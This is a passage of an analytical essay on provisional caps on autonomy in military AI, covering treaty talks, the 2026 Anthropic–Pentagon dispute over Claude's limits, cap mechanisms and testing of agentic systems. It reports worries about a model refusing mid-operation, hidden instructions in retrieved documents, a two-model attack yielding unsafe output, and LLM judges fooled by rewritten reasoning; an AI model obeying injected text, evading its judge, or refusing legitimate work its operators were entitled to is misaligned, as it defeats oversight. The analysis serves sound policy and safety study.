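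The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. They too have to work by consensus, so the states that prevented negotiations in November can also prevent a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United States argues that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

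The point about revision is sound, because a treaty that defined autonomous weapons in 2013 might fit today's networks of sensors and software badly. The argument about speed is weaker, because the American proposal would have produced a first version in 2029, two years after the draft that Austria and its partners wanted. Ratification could still have made the protocol slower to take effect. A non-binding document also gives other states less to rely on, because a government can abandon it in the middle of a war without breaking a promise.

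The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others consider existing law sufficient. They are right that the law already forbids an attack with a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. But it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets before its user's information is too old, and two careful commanders could reach different answers. Supporters of a treaty want a common answer before such weapons spread, while opponents prefer to leave the judgment to commanders, who know the circumstances.

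In 2024 Japan told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. But it said it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones, and stressed that states with advanced technology had to take part. A protocol binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 points out that Japan could be bound by limits that did not apply to China, Russia or North Korea.

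This seems the most serious argument against a treaty that the major powers refuse to join. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, but the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably stay away. The convention's own record gives some reason for hope, since its parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. But armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas several already depend on autonomy to get drones through jamming.

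### What a numbered cap means under these rules

The duties differ by kind of system roughly as follows:

| Rule | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on attacks | Binds the people who use it | Binds the people who use it | Binds the people who act on its advice |
| US rules on weapon design, testing and training | Apply | Apply | Do not apply |
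| US senior approval | Twice, unless exempt | Not needed if it has no autonomous mode | Not needed |
| Article 36 review, for parties | Required if new | Required if new | Disputed |
| UN experts' text, not binding | Applies if lethal | Does not apply if people decide the specific target and timing | Does not apply, unless it counts as a component of an autonomous weapon |
| ICRC's proposed bans and limits | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |

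None of these instruments uses a numbered level of autonomy. Capping a system at "Level 3" therefore does not determine which duties an army owes, even if the army names the scale. On Sharkey's scale, for example, a Level 3 system may be part of a semi-autonomous weapon that needs testing and a legal review.

The rules also depend on different facts about the same system. The UN experts classify a combination of weapons and components by what it can do, but exclude cases where people decide the specific target and timing. The Pentagon considers whether the weapon has a mode in which its designers meant it to act autonomously. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), uses capability too. Its example of AI in an assistance role is a vision system that draws a person's attention to objects but cannot respond to them by itself.

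Suppose an army links the vehicle detector to a munition and orders its units never to go above Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where an officer approves each attack. The software also has a Level 7 mode, which can attack without human intervention. Because of that mode, the American directive requires senior approval for the system despite the order. The answer is less certain under the experts' text, because officers choose each vehicle and the moment of attack as long as the units obey, and the experts did not settle whether this practice or the system's capability should prevail.

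A cap is more useful if it describes the facts the rules depend on. For the detector, it could read: "The program may list vehicles on this highway. An officer decides which vehicle to attack and when, and gives the order to a separate crew. The software cannot send that order in any mode." A lawyer could compare each sentence with the directive and the experts' text, and an engineer could check the last one by inspecting the software.

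## Why cap a system now if more autonomous successors are expected?

An army may limit its vehicle detector to listing targets while its engineers build a version that attacks by itself. Whether those decisions conflict depends on the reason for the cap. A provisional cap rests on something that can change, such as the software's reliability, how much it has been tested or the current law, while a principled cap rests on the view that machines should never take certain decisions, however well they perform. If engineers proved that the detector never mistakes a fuel tanker for a rocket launcher, supporters of a provisional cap would have to reconsider it, but supporters of a principled cap would not.

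Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars who filed a brief in an American court case, argue on principle that a just act of war requires a person to judge whether the particular use of force is proportionate and spares noncombatants. They regard such judgements as a matter of practical wisdom, "not mere pattern matching", so no lethal autonomous weapon could ever meet this requirement. The main question is whether a person must make the judgement for each attack. Wood, who places control in the rules that people write beforehand, would probably reply that a commander can make it in advance.

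### The case for a provisional cap

Nobody knows how often a new program will fail in war, and a cap lets an army find out before the failures kill people. Suppose the army doesn't know whether the program misidentifies one target in 1,000 or one in 20. If the program attacked 200 vehicles by itself, the army should expect an average of 0.2 mistaken attacks at the lower error rate and ten at the higher. If the army instead holds the program at Level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and officers check 200 suggested vehicles against separate drone footage, they can reject the mistaken suggestions before anyone attacks. At the higher error rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 suggestions is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so the army would almost certainly discover the problem.

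That works only if officers can recognise an error from the footage and the 200 vehicles resemble those the program will encounter later. Results from a dry summer may not hold in snow.

A cap also makes it easier to establish who is responsible. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz notes that the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. With a Level 3 program, investigators can start with the officer who chose the vehicle and gave the order. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary by the researcher Gerald Mako, warns that when software selects and attacks targets, it is less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is accountable. The cap helps less if the officer had only two minutes to decide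 and only a score to base the decision on.

Suppliers have their own interest in limits. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) argues that companies adopt restrictions that look like ethical commitments mainly to manage legal risk.

An army can also field a capped system sooner. Under the 2023 text of the American directive, a program that only lists vehicles does not need the two rounds of senior approval that an autonomous weapon generally does, so officers could start using it while testers and lawyers examine its successor. Allies may also find it easier to accept. An article in Small Wars Journal predicts that highly autonomous American systems will cause friction and legal uncertainty in joint operations if allies have not agreed on definitions and thresholds. An ally whose rules require a person to choose each target could work with the capped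 detector before reaching that agreement.

All these arguments depend on present circumstances. An army that keeps a provisional cap but never collects evidence about the system has effectively made the cap permanent without justifying that choice.

### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

The main recent test of a provisional cap is the 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court, the two began working together in 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, and as far as the company knew, the department did not object. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials insisted for the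 first time on "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make these systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted the offer.

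By the company's own account, this limit was provisional. Fortune (2026) reports that in an interview the day after his refusal, Amodei said Anthropic was "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons". CBS News adds that he was especially open to them if America's adversaries developed them. The Catholic scholars who supported Anthropic in court described their own opposition as one of principle and the company's as a response to the technology's current limitations.

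Amodei's conditions included oversight as well as reliability. WBUR (2026) quotes him asking who would oversee a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Better image recognition would not solve this problem, because even a perfectly accurate drone army would remove the soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Amodei wrote that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today", which suggests he thought this problem could also be solved.

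Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance was closer to a cap based on principle, because he called it incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic later blurred the distinction between this objection and its temporary limit on weapons when it said in a court brief that the government wanted it to abandon its "deeply held principles". Amodei's statement also gives no error rate or test that would end the weapons limit. The department therefore had Anthropic's word that the limit was temporary, but could not predict when it would end.

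The limit still allowed a great deal of military work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military had embedded Claude in classified systems, including some used in the Iran war. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) describes a brief in which four organisations argued that a "red line" at full autonomy overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI. They have a point, because a model that helps pick targets can contribute to a mistaken attack without being fully autonomous.

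### What the department answered

The department's public answer, given by its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was partly that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). Parnell also objected to the restriction itself, saying that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

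Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, was more open about future weapons. SecurityWeek reports that he said he needed a partner that would work with him on autonomy because "someday it'll be real". He said he put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and that the company offered an exception for each. He decided exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

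Parnell's and Michael's statements may be compatible, since Parnell was describing what the department wanted at the time and Michael what it might want later. "Human involvement" could also mean only a commander's decision to switch a system on. If the department really had no plans to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, the limit hardly constrained it in 2026, and the two sides mainly disagreed about who could lift it.

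Critics doubted that the department's own rules would keep people involved. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. In August, Small Wars Journal still described that requirement as American policy, so the memo seems to have left the directive in place.

Michael also feared that Claude might stop working during a battle. Fortune (2026) quotes him as wondering, "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened." In his internal memorandum, he accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" and cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports linked the episode to the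 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood.

Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on the department's classified systems, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. It described its usage policy as a contractual limit. On this account, the cap on autonomous weapons was a promise by the customer that the software did not enforce.

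Both sides are partly right. Anthropic cannot interrupt an operation, but it decides how to train the next version, and the department cannot use the old one forever. A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. Anthropic says in its brief that standard versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, and that it trained government versions to handle such material better. An army that relies on a supplier's model therefore needs to know which requests the model will refuse, whatever the contract allows.

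After Amodei's refusal, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. This barred the department and its contractors from using Claude in department work after a transition of up to six months. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled for the company in August. That ruling struck down one designation, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

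The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider. The judges disagreed about what a procurement law means, and neither reading depends on whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But while the ruling stands, a supplier that openly insists on a provisional cap risks losing all its business with the department, including work that both sides accept.

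### Why armies expect more autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate pressure toward more autonomy, because an approval gate needs a working link between the weapon and a person. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones before they reach their targets. If each drone needs approval at the end of its flight, at most 40 can attack. If operators choose every target while the link still works and the drones then home in by themselves, all 100 can attack.

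A drone has to select its own target only if it loses the link before anyone has found a target, or if the chosen target moves out of reach. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate pursuit but a weaker reason to automate target selection. Militaries will still be tempted to automate selection wherever targets hide or scatter while the drones are on their way.

Some attacks also leave too little time for human decisions. In Michael's hypersonic missile scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond. An officer who needs 36 seconds for each target, like the hurried reviewer in the earlier example, could assess only two in that time.

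People are scarce too. CSIS says a typical strike by one small Ukrainian drone takes three to six people, so 1,000 simultaneous strikes would take 3,000 to 6,000. Software that lets one person supervise 20 drones would ease the shortage, but that person could not examine 20 targets closely at once.

Finally, armies watch their rivals. Michael justified his search for more autonomous drone swarms and underwater vehicles by pointing out that China could build them too. According to Small Wars Journal, the first state to make fully autonomous strikes routine will change expectations for all others, including those that would prefer to keep people in the decision.

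### The reported test in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the most direct evidence that these pressures lead to autonomous attacks on people, but that evidence is thin. A Small Wars Journal commentary from August 2026 discusses a 10 June report of a test said to have taken place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. A swarm of ten drones, in a setting its developers called "Terminator mode", reportedly cut its own communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the final attacks.

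The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who has a commercial reason to advertise what such drones can do. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception.

Small Wars Journal suggests that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported case of fully autonomous weapons attacking people in combat. That is doubtful, because some analysts had already concluded from a 2021 UN report on Libya that the Kargu-2 drone had done so, though its maker disputes this. The Ukrainian account also gives no count of mistaken attacks. Even if it is accurate, it shows that someone tried full autonomy against soldiers, but tells us very little about whether the drones could tell fighting soldiers from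 surrendering ones.

Drones that fly without a constant human link are much better documented, and Small Wars Journal describes them as fairly common in Ukraine. Because of jamming, we would expect armies to automate navigation and pursuit well before they hand over the choice of target, and these drones fit that pattern.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

By the end of September 2026, Hegseth was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) for the American military. In *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new*, Tucker (2026) thinks the command faces a big task but will not have to start from scratch.

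The plan is good evidence that the department expects autonomy to spread. It is weaker evidence of how much the systems will be allowed to do, because "autonomous" can also describe aircraft that only fly themselves. The command could slow the removal of caps by collecting records of failures from all the armed services, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 are an obvious place to start. It could also speed up the removal if its officers came to measure success by how many autonomous weapons they fielded.

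### Does a provisional cap prepare the way?

People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle may regard a provisional cap as a concession, because it implies that a machine may eventually decide to attack, and the capped system can make that more likely. An army that connects its detector to munitions has already built most of an autonomous weapon, even if an officer approves every attack. If officers approve 99% of the program's recommendations, someone will ask why the officers are needed, although careless review would produce the same approval rate. Anthropic offered to help with research towards weapons that its policy then prohibited.

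In an intense war, commanders may also start to see taking people out of the loop as a practical necessity and not wait for formal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. A software update can give a weapon new abilities within a week, but most military rules are written for equipment that stays roughly as the army bought it.

How much this counts against provisional caps depends on the alternative. A provisional cap concedes a lot compared with a ban that the major military powers would obey, but those powers have not accepted one. For many systems, the more realistic alternative is to field the autonomous version sooner, with less evidence. A cap then gives opponents of autonomous weapons more time to argue for a permanent limit. The Catholic scholars agreed with Anthropic that today's technology is too immature for autonomous targeting, but held that no improvement would make such weapons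 acceptable.

The objection is strongest when the cap is only a software setting. If the detector has no connection to a weapon, removing the cap requires new equipment, new testing and probably a new legal review, which gives people several chances to object.

### Air defence

Michael's best examples are defensive. He asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while the soldiers on a base sleep. Suppose 20 drones reach the base within a minute, and the laser can fire every three seconds and destroys 90% of what it fires at. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the laser can fire at only 12 drones and about nine get through, compared with two if it fires without approval. A cap that required approval for every shot would clearly lead to more deaths.

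That is a good argument against applying one cap to every weapon, but not for removing the cap from a system that hunts trucks. The Pentagon's directive already exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a lower level of human control for purely defensive systems. Michael himself said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. He considered an autonomous response to the hypersonic missile low-risk because it would happen in space, where there are no civilians.

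It is also unclear whether Anthropic's limit would have exposed anyone to a missile. According to a defence official's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael asked at a meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, and Amodei's reply annoyed the Pentagon. But Michael himself said that Anthropic offered exceptions for missile defence and drone swarms. The limit applied only to Anthropic's model, and the Phalanx defends ships automatically without a language model.

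Michael's complaint about exceptions is more serious. If the military has to negotiate each one with a supplier, it may not have permission when an unforeseen threat appears. But permission for "all lawful uses" also covers offensive uses that nobody has foreseen. The parties could have defined exceptions by their features, for example by allowing autonomous fire at incoming missiles and drones wherever a person can still switch the system off. Such a rule would cover new weapons of the same kind without another negotiation.

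Defensive autonomous systems can also kill the wrong people. The Patriot was defending against missiles when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Michael's missile in space and a drone over a base where people are asleep are easier cases because fewer friendly or civilian aircraft are likely to be there. Even so, the base would need to keep its own helicopters away from the laser.

### Restraint without verification

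Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to keep a cap. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, on an invented scale where higher is better:

| | Rival keeps its cap | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep our cap | 4 | 1 |
| We automate | 3 | 2 |

With these numbers, each state would prefer that both keep their caps, but a state does worst if it alone keeps its cap. If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps its cap, a state's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from keeping its own cap and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from automating. Keeping the cap is better only if *p* is above one half. Verification can change the decision, because a state that can see its rival's restraint has good reason to match it.

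Now suppose that automating alone is worth 5 instead of 3 because of the advantage it gives. Automating is then worth 2 + 3*p, always one point more than keeping the cap, even if the rival is certain to keep its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by automating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Verification helps only if it lets a state threaten to respond later, for example by lifting its own cap as soon as it catches the rival cheating.

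Verifying a cap is hard in either case. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone with an approval gate may look identical to one without it, and a software update can remove the gate. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, so investigators may struggle to establish whether a person chose the target of an attack.

This is a serious argument against expecting one state's restraint to bring about another's, but it assumes that automating gives an advantage. If an autonomous drone often attacks the wrong vehicles or its own side, an army gains little by copying a rival that fields it. The reliability argument for a provisional cap does not depend on what China does, and it is strongest while the technology works badly. As the weapons improve, that argument weakens and the pressure from rivals grows. A state that still wants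 to hold back will then need either an agreement it can verify or a principled reason to accept the disadvantage.

One company's restraint is weaker than a state's because the company's customer can buy elsewhere. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the department's terms. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have changed who supplies the software more than what the military can do with it. Amodei conceded that having a private company settle such questions was not tenable in the long run, and thought Congress should settle them.

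### What the public accepts

Public opinion gives governments some reason to cap autonomous weapons, though less than campaigners might hope. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

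The fully autonomous lethal system received the least support in every country. Support for the lethal uses fell as the human role shrank, with the biggest drop at the last step, to full autonomy. This matches the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons fairly well, since people were more comfortable with software that proposes a target than with software that attacks one.

But in most of these countries, the public did not reject even the autonomous system. Its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have received less support.

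The survey also tested whether people who oppose lethal autonomy on principle dislike military AI in general. It asked respondents how much they agreed with statements such as "machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control." Their answers were almost unrelated to their support for the six uses taken together. The best predictor of that support was belief in AI's benefits to society, with each extra point associated with about 0.45 points more support. Hawkish views on the use of force came second, at 0.17 points. Principled opposition was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition.

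People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which surprised the researchers. They suggest, among other explanations, that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous do not want their own army to go without it while others build it. If so, warnings about AI could increase some people's support for autonomous weapons. The survey can't confirm this, because respondents took it only once and it had no questions about rivals' weapons.

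Jungherr and colleagues did not ask whether a cap should be temporary or permanent, and they ran their survey before the Anthropic dispute became public. Their sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. In the countries they surveyed, a government that kept people in charge of lethal attacks would follow public preferences, but one that lifted a cap for a defensive system might meet little resistance.

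## What would justify raising a cap, and who decides?

Anthropic described its limit on autonomous weapons as temporary but named no test that would end it. An army that caps its own vehicle detector can be more exact by writing down what the program may do now, what evidence would justify letting it do more, and who has to agree. That document matters less if someone can remove the cap without reading it, so the first step is to establish what keeps the cap in place.

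### Four ways to impose a cap

A cap can rest on policy, on a contract, on the software's interface, or on the absence of any link to a weapon.

A policy cap is an order not to use some of the autonomy a system is capable of. Just Security notes that militaries field some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", and the Altius drone seems to be an example. A new order can lift such a cap in minutes without changing how the drone looks. The US Department of Defense forbids the heads of its combatant commands, who run operations, from using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires senior review unless senior officials have approved it. This rule restricts who may lift the cap, but it doesn't physically stop anyone from doing so.

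The rules behind a policy cap can change too. According to CSIS, the June 2026 presidential memorandum requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year. A law would be harder to change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in June that would impose a framework for autonomous weapons built on human judgment and responsibility. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it would make some limits more durable but not necessarily stricter.

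A supplier and a customer can agree on a cap in their contract, but American suppliers now have little power to insist on one. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI. The order may apply more narrowly, since Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes the wording as a "repeated pattern of conduct". Agencies can grant waivers for up to a year, and the National Security Agency reportedly has one for an Anthropic model. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also bars companies from disabling models the government has deployed. A contract can still include a cap that the customer wants. For example, an army could order a detector with no attack mode and refuse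 any version that has one.

An interface cap is an approval button, a password or a missing menu option. The developer can remove it with an update, and if the software only hides a mode, an administrator may be able to switch it on. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that engineers can correct unintended behaviour fast enough. That requirement is sensible, but it also means engineers can quickly remove the weapon's approval step.

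A cap is usually hardest to lift when it depends on there being no link between the program and the weapon, because someone has to build one. On a shared military network, however, creating that link may take only a new access permission. Inspectors would then have to check what the program's account can reach as well as what equipment the program has.

| Cap | What holds it in place | Who can lift it in practice | What the change leaves behind |
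|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | An order or regulation | The official who issued it, or a unit that ignores it | Perhaps only a new order |
| Contract | A promise | Both parties, or a customer who changes supplier | A new or amended contract |
| Interface | A missing or locked control | The developer or an administrator | A new version or a changed setting |
| No link to a weapon | No route for a command | Engineers or network administrators | New equipment or access rights |

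### A dial for human checks

An army can also set a fixed cap on autonomy in the last stage of targeting and let autonomy vary in the earlier stages. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College describe such a design in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expected a war between large armies to produce thousands of targets a day. If analysts had to re-inspect every detection, targets would wait in a queue and might escape. The design therefore uses software to determine which stages need a human check for each target.

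That software, a "fuzzy logic controller", combines the image classifier's confidence with the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial, both on a scale from 0 to 100. "Fuzzy" means that a value can belong partly to two categories, so a small change near a boundary does not abruptly change the result.

In Lowrance and colleagues' example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules apply, one for each pairing, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule has a value of 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller averages these values and chooses minimum involvement if the average is below 0.25 and maximum if it is above 0.75.

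If the designer gave these four rules the values 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the target gets moderate involvement. If the commander turns the dial to 100, only the two rules for high risk tolerance apply. If both have the value 0, the target gets minimum involvement, even though the picture and the classifier haven't changed.

- At maximum involvement, people verify the AI's output at every stage, including detection, the choice of weapon and the check for danger to civilians or friendly troops.
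- At moderate involvement, they step in if the classifier's confidence or the risk estimate fails a strict threshold.
- At minimum involvement, the software runs all these stages by itself.

In all three cases, an officer has to validate the target and authorise the attack, so the system never goes above Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, whatever setting the commander chooses.

The design makes a commander's choice explicit, which is better than letting checks lapse because everyone is busy. But the confidence score comes from the same classifier whose mistakes the checks are meant to catch. A classifier trained on summer images may misclassify winter images with high confidence. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that unfamiliar conditions cause errors, and they want analysts to spot-check raw imagery because otherwise nobody will notice targets the AI missed. At the minimum level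 of human involvement, the authorising officer also receives a file that no other person has checked, and hurried reviewers miss many errors.

They have not tested the design. They suggest that a later version could learn when to request human help, with rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct its earlier decisions. That would be risky, because reviewers who approve nearly everything would train the controller to request fewer checks, which would raise the cap on the earlier stages without anyone deciding to.

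### An assurance case for one function

The dial records how much risk a commander will accept. Engineers measure the risk itself with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why those observations support the claim in real use. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider the argument the weak point for AI agents. An army can run every required test and still not know whether the results apply in the field.

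Suppose the vehicle detector also recommends when to send an unarmed camera drone for a second look, and an operator must order each flight. The army wants the program to redirect the drone without waiting for an order, while the operator watches and can call it back. This change would move one function from A2 (recommendation) to A3 (supervised action) on Zheng and colleagues' scale.

A camera flight is a good first candidate for a higher cap by the standards those researchers applied at ExxonMobil. They allowed their data-engineering agent to act at A3 because people could check its output against known facts, its chains of reasoning were short and its repairs were reversible. They held a second system at A2, although it was technically capable of A3. That system advises engineers on oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. Nobody can check its conclusions against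 an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. A camera flight resembles the data repairs, because the operator can recall the drone and the footage soon shows whether the flight was useful. A strike is more like the choice of well equipment, because nobody can undo it.

The army could claim: "The program may redirect one unarmed drone within a marked area over this highway, in daylight and dry weather. Fewer than one redirection in 1,000 will take the drone outside the area or away from troops it is assigned to protect. The operator can recall it within ten seconds." A claim that the program "flies drones safely" would be too vague to test.

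The evidence for raising a cap would include logs from when the program only made recommendations, live trials of the new function, and trials in which the radio link fails or a mock enemy sets out decoys. Testers would also measure how quickly operators notice a bad redirection while doing their other work.

The argument then needs evidence that those trials matched conditions on the highway, with the same software and drone, similar traffic and equally busy operators. The operators' approval rate would not be enough, so the army would also need an independent judgement of a sample of cases, including times when the program should have recommended a flight and didn't.

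Even a convincing case would justify only the camera flights, because accurate redirection is very weak evidence that the program could choose a vehicle to attack.

### What 240 testing practices assume

The detector is a fairly simple program. Agents that choose their own tools and sources are much harder to test. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions and that agents weaken all of them:

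| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise their own sequences of actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different effects |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose their sources, and a retrieved document may contain hidden instructions |
| The set of connected tools and services is fixed | Agents may gain tools, databases and sub-agents after certification |
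| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early variations spread |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their goals, and useful adaptation can look the same as drift |
| Parts behave in combination much as they do alone | One agent's output, often in ordinary language, becomes another's input |
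| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents are opaque and fast, and one person may have to supervise many |

Some of the examples show how an ordinary test could miss a serious failure. In one, an agent that manages forces proposes transferring a maintenance unit and, separately, transferring the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" may sample only the harmless one. In another, an agent keeps a picture of nearby ships and hands it to each new watch of officers, with its own guesses mixed in among the observations. Its behaviour changes as those guesses build up, but nothing prompts a retest because nobody has installed an update.

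Combining parts can also make them unsafe. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, compared with less than 3% of the time when attacking either model alone.

They conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that a whole system of agents will behave acceptably. Of the ten narrower claims they examine, they single out four as recoverable, provided that the methods for testing them mature:

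- People can trust the agent for a specified role under specified conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already limit their claims to certain roads and weather, but an enemy will try to change the conditions.
- Evaluators can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, by examining each step. Using another language model as the judge is unreliable. In one study they cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.
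- Separate software checks important actions against precise rules and blocks violations before they take effect.
- Testers know how much the agent's behaviour varies when it repeats a task from the same starting point, so they can tell ordinary variation from a real change.

The other six claims concern tracing and correcting changes in behaviour and testing groups of agents together.

The claim about precise rules is the most useful one for caps, because a checker can enforce "the program may not send a fire order" but not "the program should redirect drones sensibly." So it should be easier to show that a cap works than to show that raising it would be safe.

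Richard and colleagues did not assess how to test the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the agent. An army making the case for *supervised* action would have to fill that gap with experiments on its own operators. They also inferred the problems from how agents and testing methods work, without running tests, and classified programmes may have solutions they could not see. Their findings give good reason to distrust a broad assurance, but they don't show that any particular system is unsafe.

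### Three thousand trials without a failure

The claim about the camera drone set a limit of one failure in 1,000. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is:

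*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

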